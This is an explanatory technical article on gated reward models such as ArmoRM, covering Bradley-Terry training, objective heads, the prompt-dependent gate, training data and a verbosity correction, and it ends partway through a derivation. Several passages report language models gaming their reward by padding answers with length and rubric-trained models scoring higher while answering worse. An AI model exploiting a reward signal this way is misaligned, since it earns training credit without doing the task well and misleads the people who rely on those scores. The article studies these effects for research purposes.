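# Gated reward models: letting the prompt decide which preference dimensions count

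## What a gated reward model is

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. A gated reward model scores each answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. A small network, the gate, then uses the prompt alone to set how much each quality counts towards the final score. The best-documented example is ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which Wang, Xiong and colleagues presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024).

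### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score any answer to a prompt. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People could not grade every answer, so the reward model stands in for them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares it to the environment that supplies rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers have to learn the reward from human choices.

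The most common reward model, according to Lambert, rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score s(A) and answer B the score s(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers A. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.20. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores strongly towards the opposite order. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same results.

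### What a single score hides

The reward model learns from comparisons that record which answer won but not why. The winner may have been more accurate, more polite, or just longer. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, describes human preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number".

People seem to find the separate dimensions easier to judge than overall quality. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) split 200 pairs of texts into two groups. Annotators ranked the pairs in the first group directly. For the second group, they scored five qualities, including readability and logic, before giving an overall verdict. They agreed more often on the individual qualities than on the direct rankings, and scoring the qualities first also made their overall verdicts agree more often. This was a small test on one kind of task, but it matters because annotators generally agree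 on only 60 to 75% of pairs.

Wang and colleagues were more specifically worried about length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, had trained language models against ordinary reward models and measured where the gains came from. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Improvement at equal length accounted for 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from writing longer answers. That share was 27% for dialogues and 53% for technical questions, their other two datasets. They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded the language model only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of simulated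 comparisons, compared with 58% for the one trained with the learned reward model.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers can be better, but a single score doesn't show whether a long answer scored well for its quality or its length. Wang and colleagues illustrate what they want with a hypothetical reward model whose score for an answer breaks down into 40% helpfulness and 60% length. A developer could see the length bias in that breakdown and change the weighting to 100% helpfulness.

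Splitting up the score does not by itself remove padding, though. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines training with rubrics, where a language model grades each answer against a written list of criteria. A judge model preferred the rubric-trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs. Yet only 0–1% of those preferred answers passed a check for redundancy, compared with 35–42% for the model before that training. Separate criteria help against padding only if one of them penalises it heavily enough to change the ranking.

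### Objectives, heads and the gate

An objective is one quality on which the reward model scores a response. To score several objectives, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with output layers called heads. Each head turns the language model's internal features (the numbers it computes from the text) into a score for one objective. ArmoRM has 19 heads.

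Ranking and training still need a single number. Scalarisation is the step that produces it, and the simplest version is a weighted sum with fixed weights, the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid. Their gate takes the features of the prompt and outputs one weight per head, with no weight below zero and all of them adding up to one. For three objectives the whole computation is:

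prompt → weights w₁, w₂, w₃; prompt and response → scores s₁, s₂, s₃; final score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

In an example with invented numbers, a prompt asks how to make a poisonous gas from household cleaners, and the gate outputs 0.15 for helpfulness, 0.15 for correctness and 0.70 for safety. A response with working instructions scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 on the three heads, so its final score is 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.29. For a maths exercise about the flight of a cannonball, the gate outputs 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, in the same order.

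| Prompt and response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Gated score | Equal fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas: working instructions | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Gas: declines, warns what not to mix | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Cannonball: full solution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Cannonball: vague and evasive | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The gate ranks both pairs correctly. If the gate applied the gas prompt's weights to the cannonball exercise, the evasive answer would win by 0.80 to 0.76. Wang and colleagues base their design on the same intuition, that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe response and much less when it asks for help with a maths problem.

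But equal fixed weights also rank both pairs correctly, though by smaller margins. A gate is necessary only when prompts call for opposite trade-offs. Suppose that on each of two prompts, one response is 0.3 better than its rival on helpfulness and 0.3 worse on safety. If people prefer the more helpful response on the first prompt and the safer one on the second, a gate can rank both pairs correctly by changing the weights between prompts. Fixed weights can't, because a weighted sum ranks responses only by their score differences, which are the same on both prompts.

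How often real prompts conflict in this way has to be measured, but it may not be very often, because the heads also take the prompt as input. If the safety head gives every answer to a maths problem roughly the same score, the weight on safety hardly affects the ranking, and a gate has little to correct. Experiments therefore need to test whether a gate learns weights that suit each prompt from preference data, and whether those weights rank answers better than the best fixed weights.

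Because no weight is negative, a gate cannot rank a response above one that scores higher on every objective. It also cannot turn a reward for length into a penalty, so Wang and colleagues subtract a length correction from the scores before applying the weights.

### The link to mixtures of experts

Wang and colleagues describe their gate as a mixture-of-experts method. The idea comes from *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). When one neural network learns several subtasks, learning one tends to interfere with what it has learnt for the others. Jacobs and colleagues instead trained several small "expert" networks along with a gating network, which takes the same input and outputs each expert's share. Like ArmoRM's gate, the gating network ends in a softmax function, which computes the shares by dividing the exponential of each raw output by the sum of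 all the exponentials.

They tested the system on four vowels spoken by 75 people. It matched the final accuracy of ordinary networks and reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data. Most of the experts were unnecessary, since in every run all but two or three ended up with a share of almost zero.

A gated reward model keeps the gate from the 1991 system but uses a different kind of expert. Each expert in the 1991 system produces a complete answer for its portion of the cases, whereas each head in ArmoRM scores every response on its own dimension.

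A second difference matters for training. Jacobs and colleagues warned against blending the experts' outputs, because experts that learn from the blend's error compensate for one another instead of specialising. They made an exception for an earlier system by Hampshire and Waibel, who trained each expert separately on a subtask chosen in advance. ArmoRM resembles that system. It has named heads, meaning that each learns from ratings of a stated quality, and they finish training before the gate starts. Other designs use latent heads, which learn from plain preferences and are interpreted afterwards. The warning applies to latent heads if they learn together with the gate from one blended score.

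Today "mixture of experts" more often refers to a design inside large language models, in which routers at many layers send each token to a few expert sub-networks. The purpose, as Quan explains, is to enlarge the model while keeping the amount of computation nearly unchanged. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active at a time. The experts in such models have no assigned quality such as safety. A reward model's gate, by contrast, runs once per prompt and weights a short list of scores. It saves no computation, because all the heads run anyway.

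*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) combines the two ideas. It puts experts for different objectives inside the language model that writes the answers, and its gate recomputes their mix at every layer.

### Who introduced it and where it is in use

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a hand-written forerunner, in which Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta used the safety score if the prompt carried a safety tag or the safety score was below 0.15, and otherwise used the helpfulness score. The tag works like a gate whose weights can only be zero or one. The threshold works differently because it depends on the response, which ArmoRM's gate does not take as input.

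Quan stated in a March 2024 paper that it was the first to use mixtures of experts in reward modelling. A classifier sends each input to one of five task-specific reward models, such as those for roleplay and text creation. Within each model, a small network produces one score from several experts on separate capabilities. Because it merges the experts' internal features rather than their finished scores, there is no list of weights to read. In a post of 29 May 2024, Wang and colleagues announced ArmoRM, which has named objectives and a visible weight for each.

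Researchers have kept using gated reward models since. Lou, Yan and colleagues released *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* and say ArmoRM inspired its gate over five objectives. Its download page has shown 62,006 downloads in a month, though the count doesn't measure how people used the model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias, included ArmoRM among the five reward models it tested. Other work changes what the gate mixes or what it takes as input. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) uses the prompt to mix several Bradley-Terry models, so the weights apply to preference probabilities rather than scores. *PrefMoE* (2026) applies the idea to control tasks, with a gate that takes a whole sequence of states and actions as input.

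Less is public about production systems, and the rewards that companies have published adapt to the prompt by other means. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) added a weighted sum of yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a response contains an apology or judgemental language, to an ordinary reward model. The set of judgements depends on the kind of response the prompt calls for, with 20 features where the model should refuse outright and 18 where it should comply.

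*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI computed the reward for safety-related prompts for GPT-5. It multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between zero and one, so a response that scores zero on safety gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. A weighted sum does not guarantee this. With the gas prompt's weights from the example above, a response that scored zero on safety would still get some reward for being helpful and correct.

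DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models for DeepSeek-V4. On tasks without an automatic check, a language model guided by rubrics judges the answers. Rubrics can also directly specify which criteria count for each prompt, as a gate does. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to research a question and write up the findings, gives each question its own criteria and weights.

None of these published reward designs uses a learned gate like ArmoRM's. This is weak evidence that companies don't use one, because they disclose only part of their training methods.

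## Choosing and training the objective heads

A gate can only reweight the scores the heads supply, so the developer has to choose and train the heads first. ArmoRM's first stage is a simple way to do this.

### ArmoRM's regression stage

Wang and colleagues started with a Llama-3 8B reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They removed the layer that produced its single score and froze the rest, called the backbone. They then ran each prompt x and response y through the backbone together and saved the features at the last token, a vector f(x, y) of 4,096 numbers.

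Each head consists of 4,096 weights, written wᵢ. It multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the products, which gives the score wᵢ · f(x, y). If rᵢ is the response's rating on objective i, training minimises the average over all examples of

Σᵢ (wᵢ · f(x, y) − rᵢ)²

where i runs over the 19 objectives. This is ordinary linear regression. Because the features never change, Wang and colleagues could compute them once and fit the heads on a CPU with a standard solver.

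Freezing the backbone also keeps the heads independent. Each head's weights appear in only one term of the sum, so the loss splits into 19 separate regressions. Bad ratings for honesty can't distort the safety head, and a developer could add a twentieth objective without refitting the others. But each head can use only the information already in the backbone's features.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the backbone's features hold much of the information the heads need even without preference training. The researchers fitted five heads to frozen Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When they first trained the backbone as a Bradley-Terry reward model, as Dong and colleagues had done for ArmoRM's, the finished models averaged 66.0% and 68.1% respectively on four benchmarks. With heads fitted to the original language models, the averages were 64.7%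 and 66.0%.

Other developers train more than a linear head for each objective. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask good research questions, keeps the backbone frozen but gives each objective a small Transformer network that reads the last 50 tokens of the output. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) trains the backbone together with five linear heads. This lets the backbone's features adapt to the ratings, but the heads are no longer independent.

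### The 19 objectives and their ratings

Wang and colleagues collected ratings from eight public datasets, with about 585,000 examples in total.

| Dataset | Examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | safety |
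| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability (all for code) |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own; adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following |

The list of objectives reflects the available data more than any theory of what makes a good answer. Five heads score code and only one scores safety. Some objectives, such as UltraFeedback's overall score and Capybara's overall quality, rate the answer as a whole rather than a separate quality.

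Merging the datasets caused three problems. The first was that they used different scales. HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4, UltraFeedback's run from 1 to 10, and BeaverTails labels responses as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues rescaled everything to lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. This aligns the ranges but not the spreads. HelpSteer's coherence ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.15 after rescaling, while evenly split binary labels have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the heads' scores differ in spread in the same way, equal gating weights would give safety more influence than coherence.

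Some objectives also looked like duplicates. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include helpfulness ratings, and HelpSteer's correctness resembles UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues kept these objectives separate because different judges had applied different rubrics. Two hundred people in the United States rated HelpSteer, and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, so a merged head would have had to fit two standards.

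Finally, most ratings were missing. A HelpSteer example has ratings for only 5 of the 19 objectives, so Wang and colleagues left the other 14 terms out of its loss. Each head therefore learns only from examples rated on its objective. The code-readability head, for instance, is trained only on code but still scores poems when the model is used, so the gate has to learn to give that score almost no weight.

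The download page for ArmoRM, which the RLHFlow project released, includes an example from HelpSteer's validation set. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response lists nine words, one of them twice.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–4) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| ArmoRM's prediction | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

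On the rescaled ratings, the five squared errors add up to about 0.048, and verbosity accounts for two-fifths of that.

### What absolute ratings keep

Developers often convert ratings like UltraFeedback's into pairs before training, recording only which response scored higher. Wang and colleagues object that this discards information. A pair with scores of 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 2 and 3, although the first gap is four times as large. The label also doesn't show how good the responses are, so two poor responses rated 1 and 2 get the same label as two good ones rated 4 and 5.

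The size of the gap matters particularly for a gated model because the final score adds up differences on several objectives, and a large gain in correctness should be able to outweigh a small loss in style. Regression gives the heads targets that preserve the size of each difference. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) also supports regression, describing such models as better at capturing small differences between similar responses and at separating real helpfulness from length.

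But the extra detail is useful only if raters use the scale the same way. When Wang, Dong and colleagues began collecting HelpSteer2, agreement between their annotators was 0.47 for helpfulness and only 0.17 for coherence, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines, repeated checks and the removal of inconsistent annotations raised these figures to 0.79 and 0.43. Even then, a coherence head would learn from much noisier targets than a helpfulness head.

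### Named heads or latent heads

Named heads like ArmoRM's depend on such ratings, and good ones are expensive. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators, had at least three of them rate each response, and discarded about half of the annotations. The final dataset has 10,681 pairs of responses. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak scoring of many multi-objective models to the scarcity of good ratings. To compensate, they train the heads jointly with an ordinary preference score.

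Language models can supply ratings more cheaply. For ProbeRM, two of them rated 20,000 responses on accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. Heads trained this way learn to score by the raters' rubric. Wang, Wu and colleagues derived their rubric from just 70 preference pairs and acknowledge that the five qualities reflect that narrow sample. The heads' names also don't describe everything they score. Concise responses score higher on clarity, while both unjustified refusals and disallowed content lower the compliance score. A developer who wanted to weight safety separately would find that compliance already covers part of it, so it is worth reading the rubric before relying on a head's name.

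Latent heads don't require ratings. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each preference label comes from one of several hidden groups of people with different tastes. It adds a linear head for each group to a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model and trains the heads on preference pairs, together with a network that estimates each group's weight from the prompt. The developer chooses the number of heads but not what they measure.

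Shen and colleagues then tested each head on pairs that had separate labels for different qualities. These are the results for five of the ten heads they trained on a dataset called RPR, as the percentage of pairs in which the head chose the response that was better on the stated quality:

| Head | Clarity | Scientific rigour | Factual accuracy | Creativity | Linguistic creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
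| 1 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 86 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 95 | 96 | 33 | 28 |
| 8 | 28 | 21 | 31 | 90 | 95 |
| 9 | 92 | 89 | 87 | 46 | 65 |
| 10 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 26 | 23 |

The heads clearly specialised, and a developer could reasonably call Head 4 "rigour" and Head 8 "creativity". But Head 1 scored the less accurate response higher in 92% of the factual-accuracy pairs. If a gate gave Head 1 a large weight on a history question, the reward model would reward errors. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend auditing latent heads with safety datasets, switching off any that score the rejected responses higher, and having people read the responses that each head scores highest.

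Their training data also made specialisation easier than usual. They built the pairs from ratings of separate qualities, so the same two responses could appear once with the first preferred for clarity and again with the second preferred for creativity. They also removed training pairs in which the same response was preferred on every quality. Ordinary preference data have only one verdict per pair, so such conflicts are much harder to see.

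The advantage over a single head shrank when the training data was more ordinary. With RPR training data, the full system averaged 82.2% on the RPR test, against 65.9% for a single head. When Shen and colleagues trained both on a large collection of ordinary preference pairs, the full system averaged 81.1% and the single head 80.0%. Most of the change came from the single head, which no longer had to learn from contradictory labels. Latent heads save the cost of ratings, but this test gives little reason to expect a large gain from them on ordinary preferences.

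### DMoERM's experts for tasks and capabilities

Quan's DMoERM learns named qualities, which Quan calls capability points, from comparisons instead of ratings. It first divides the work by task, because training on mixed tasks hurt performance. A reward model trained only on roleplay ranked 56.7% of roleplay pairs correctly, compared with 52.0% for one also trained on chitchat and text creation.

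Quan trains each of the five task models in three phases. In the first, he trains a base model on 60% of the task's human preference data. In the second, he uses LoRA to add a small set of extra weights, called an expert, to the base model for each capability point. Roleplay has six capability points, including empathy and conversational sense. A commercial language model, Ernie Bot, supplies the labels by comparing two responses on one capability at a time. Quan runs each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and keeps only the pairs for which the two results agree. In the third phase, he trains a small network on the remaining 40% of the human data to combine the experts' features.

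For roleplay, the base model levelled off at 56% accuracy on human preferences, and the combined model peaked at 68%. The individual experts reached 80–86%, but they were tested on Ernie Bot's labels, and only on pairs where its answers were consistent. The rise from 56% to 68% overstates what the experts add, because the combined model learned from preference data that the base model had not seen. Quan reports an improvement of 6 to 8 percentage points over other methods trained on the same data.

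Each of Quan's experts changes the model's internal features for its own capability, whereas ArmoRM's heads all use the same features. Quan's experts can therefore differ more, but the model has to process the text separately for each one.

### Why heads correlate

If two heads always rank responses in the same order, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the ranking. Some correlation is expected because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Wang, Dong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer's human ratings. In HelpSteer2 it is 0.94. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity is much lower, at 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Heads that predict these ratings well will reproduce these correlations.

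Reading the same features can add to the overlap. The correlation between the scores of heads i and j is

wᵢᵀCwⱼ / √(wᵢᵀCwᵢ × wⱼᵀCwⱼ)

where C is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much they vary and how far they vary together. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 1. One head adds them and the other subtracts the second from the first. Their weight vectors are at right angles, yet their scores have a correlation of (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8, because the first feature dominates both. A backbone that has already learned to predict one overall preference may well have a dominant direction of this kind, running from bad answers to good ones.

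Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, looked for overlap inside ArmoRM's backbone by using contrasting examples to find a direction in the features for each of four qualities. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, so at least two of the qualities had nearly the same direction. In Skywork, a reward model with a single score, they ranged from 0.53 to 0.92. These figures describe the backbone, not the 19 heads, and the example above shows that cosines can differ greatly from correlations between scores. Wang and colleagues say that most of the heads correlate highly with verbosity, but give no figures.

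Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the overlap between ProbeRM's heads directly. For each of 200 good responses, they had a language model write five versions, each worse on a single quality, and people checked and corrected the edits. The table shows how far each head's average score fell, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality made worse | Accuracy head | Compliance head | Clarity head | Coverage head | Fidelity head |
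|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Whichever quality was damaged, the score from its own head fell furthest, and Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads distinguish the five qualities. But every head's score fell most when clarity was damaged, and the accuracy score fell four times as much from unclear writing as from factual errors. The clarity edits may have been more severe. Even so, a developer cannot conclude from a low accuracy score from this model that the response contains a mistake.

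Each head does capture some information that the others don't. Wang, Wu and colleagues removed from each head's scores, and from the corresponding ratings, whatever the average of the other four could predict. The remaining scores for each head still had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.79 with the remaining ratings.

### Measuring the overlap before adding a gate

A developer can check whether heads overlap by having every head score at least two responses to each of a set of held-out prompts. The developer then correlates the heads' score differences between responses to the same prompt. Correlating raw scores can mislead, because all the heads may give lower scores on hard prompts, which makes them look alike even if they rank the responses to each prompt differently.

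With many heads, it helps to reduce the table of correlations to one number. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) does this for the dimensions on which it rates chat models, using the participation ratio:

effective number of dimensions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much variation lies along each independent direction. Three heads with correlations of 0.9 between every pair have eigenvalues of 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so they count as only 1.15 effective heads. With correlations of 0.3, they count as 2.5. In the chat-model study, one direction accounted for 71% of the variation in nine rating dimensions, so the formula gives fewer than two effective dimensions.

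A gate can still matter when two heads are highly correlated, because the heads may disagree on some pairs. If the two heads' score differences follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the heads rank a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of pairs in opposite orders, where ρ is the correlation between the differences. That is 33% of pairs at a correlation of 0.5 and still 11% at 0.94. Many of these disagreements will be small and possibly noise, so the developer should also check whether people's preferences on these pairs depend on the prompt.

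Comparing the heads with the original ratings helps to explain why the heads are correlated. If the ratings are just as correlated, the raters hardly separated the qualities, and a better backbone won't help. If the heads are much more correlated than the ratings, the features are more likely the problem, and separate experts or a trainable backbone might help. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated. Heads 4 and 10 look like candidates because their results in the paper's table are so similar. Merging also makes the gate's weights easier to interpret, since the gate can split weight between two near-identical heads in any proportion.

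The last check measures how much the extra heads improve the ranking before a gate is added. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with tuned, fixed weights for its five heads. Using the helpfulness head alone lowered the score by only 1.0%. ProbeRM's five heads, averaged equally, scored 67.0% across both model sizes, compared with 66.4% for one head trained on the average rating.

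Small gains like these are expected from linear heads on a frozen backbone. With fixed weights gᵢ, the final score is Σᵢ gᵢ(wᵢ · f) = (Σᵢ gᵢwᵢ) · f, which is the score of a single head with weights Σᵢ gᵢwᵢ. Splitting that head into 19 lets a developer inspect the parts, but unless the weights change with the prompt, one linear head can produce all the same rankings.

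## Training the gate

Once the heads are in place, the gate has to learn how much each one should count for a given prompt. No dataset records the right weights, so training uses preference pairs and adjusts the weights so that the final score matches the choices people made.

### ArmoRM's gate and its data

The gate's input is the backbone's features at the last token of the prompt, a vector f(x) of 4,096 numbers. The prompt x includes any earlier turns of the conversation. A Llama model processes text from left to right, so these features can't depend on the response, and two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. Wang and colleagues note that the features require no extra computation, because the backbone already computes them when it processes the prompt and response.

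The vector passes through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, which replace negative values with zero (the ReLU function). An output layer then produces one raw number per head. These numbers are the logits, z₁ to z₁₉, and the softmax turns them into gating weights:

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every head gets a weight above zero. If all 19 logits are equal, each weight is about 0.053. Adding 1 to one head's logit multiplies its weight by about 2.7 relative to each of the others.

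The gate has about 6.3 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the backbone but about 80 times as many as the 19 heads combined. Overfitting is therefore a bigger risk for the gate than for the heads.

The gate trains on ten preference datasets, with about a million pairs in total. Wang and colleagues give no count for PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, so the count below comes from the dataset's name.

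| Dataset | Pairs | Also used to train the heads |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | yes |
| Prometheus 2 Preference Collection | 200,000 | no |
| HH-RLHF | 157,000 | no |
| SHP | 93,000 | no |
| PRM-Phase-2 | 80,000 | no |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | yes |
| HelpSteer | 37,000 | yes |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 30,000 | no |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | yes |
| Argilla-Math-Preferences | 2,400 | yes |

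The mix of datasets affects what the gate can learn. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain offensive content, included to teach models which responses are safe, and they provide most of the training signal for raising the weight on safety. UltraFeedback supplies a third of all pairs, so the preferences in its judge's ratings strongly influence the weights for everyday prompts.

Five of the datasets, with 44% of the pairs, had already supplied ratings for training the heads. A head may predict those ratings better than ratings of new responses, so the gate could learn to give it too much weight. The risk is probably small for linear heads fitted to tens of thousands of examples, but a developer with enough data could avoid it by training the heads and the gate on separate datasets.

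The backbone and the heads stay frozen in this stage, so for each pair the gate needs only the prompt's features and the heads' scores for the two responses. Wang and colleagues computed the features once, saved them, and trained the gate on a single graphics card. They ran 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, which is about ten passes through the data. They used the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate that started at 0.001 and then decayed.

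### The loss and its scale

Let Δrᵢ be head i's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, after the length correction described below. The difference between the two final scores is then ΔR = Σᵢ gᵢΔrᵢ. The gate minimises the Bradley-Terry loss with one addition, a scale β:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔR)), loss = −log p

Here p is the predicted probability of the recorded preference. β starts at 100, and training adjusts it along with the gate. β doesn't affect which response scores higher, because it multiplies both scores equally. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) left β out of the loss in the post that announced the model and added it in the paper.

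β is necessary because the score differences are so small. The heads predict ratings between 0 and 1, and the final score is a weighted average of their corrected scores. A typical difference might be 0.05. With β = 1, that gives a probability of only 0.51, and even a difference of 1 gives just 0.73. With β = 100, a difference of 0.05 gives 0.99.

The scale also affects which heads the gate weights most heavily. Suppose head A ranks every pair correctly, but always by a margin of 0.01. Head B ranks 70% of pairs correctly and 30% wrongly, always by a margin of 0.1.

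| | Average loss using only head A | Average loss using only head B |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.688 | 0.674 |
| β = 100 | 0.313 | 3.000 |

With β = 1, head B has the lower loss because its large correct differences outweigh its mistakes. With β = 100, confident mistakes add so much to the loss that the reliable head's loss is far lower. A developer who leaves β out may therefore train a gate that gives more weight to heads with widely spread scores than to heads that rank well.

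### What pushes a weight up or down

The gradient on a head's logit shows how one pair changes the weights. By the chain rule, it is the product of two parts. The loss changes with the score difference at the rate

∂loss/∂ΔR = −β(1 − p)

Raising logit i raises gᵢ and lowers every other weight, because the weights must add up to one. For the softmax, ∂gᵢ/∂zᵢ = gᵢ(1 − gᵢ), and ∂gⱼ/∂zᵢ = −gᵢgⱼ for every other head j. Multiplying each change by that head's Δr and adding them up gives

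∂ΔR/∂zᵢ = gᵢ(Δrᵢ − ΔR)

so the whole gradient is

∂loss/∂zᵢ = −β(1 − p) gᵢ (Δrᵢ − ΔR)

If two heads each have a weight of 0.5, and the first scores the chosen response 0.04 higher than the rejected one while the second scores it 0.01 lower, then ΔR = 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.015. With β = 100, p is 0.82. The gradient is −100 × 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.025, or about −0.23, for the first logit and about +0.23 for the second. Training moves against the gradient, so the first head gains weight and the second loses it. If a step raised the first logit by 0.23 and lowered the second by the same amount, the weights would become 0.61 and 0.39, and p would rise to 0.89.

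In practice, the step changes the logits through the network's parameters, so prompts with similar features get similar logit changes. A head gains weight on a kind of prompt if it does well on many pairs of that kind.

Because each head's difference is compared with ΔR, a head can rank a pair correctly and still lose weight. If the differences were 0.04 and 0.01, both heads would favour the chosen response, but the second would lose weight because its difference is below the average. The factor gᵢ means that a head with a weight of 0.001 gets almost no gradient, however well it separates the pair. A head that loses nearly all its weight early in training therefore recovers slowly. The factor 1 − p concentrates training on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. It would be 4.5 times as large if ΔR in the example were −0.015 instead of 0.015.

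The formula doesn't use the heads' names, so the gate gives more weight to whichever heads separate the chosen response from the rejected one, whether or not a person would call them relevant. If the code-readability head happens to score clear recipes much higher than muddled ones, it will gain weight on cooking prompts. This is a real possibility, as shown by the example that RLHFlow publishes with the model, where code complexity has the largest coefficient, 0.199, for a request for synonyms of "beautiful".

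### The verbosity correction

Because most of ArmoRM's heads correlate with verbosity and the gate can't penalise length by itself, Wang and colleagues correct every head's score before training the gate:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verb

Here r_verb is the score from the HelpSteer verbosity head, and λᵢ is a constant for head i, chosen so that r′ᵢ and r_verb have a Spearman correlation of zero on UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares how two scores rank the responses and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. No simple formula gives the right λᵢ, but the correlation can only fall as λᵢ rises, so a developer can find the value by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

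For example, suppose λ is 0.5 for the helpfulness head. A long response scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.80 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 0.65 and 0.40. The long response has the higher original helpfulness score, but after the correction it scores 0.30 and the shorter one scores 0.45.

Substituting the corrected scores into the weighted sum shows what happens to verbosity overall:

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(rᵢ − λᵢ r_verb) = Σᵢ gᵢrᵢ − (Σᵢ gᵢλᵢ) r_verb

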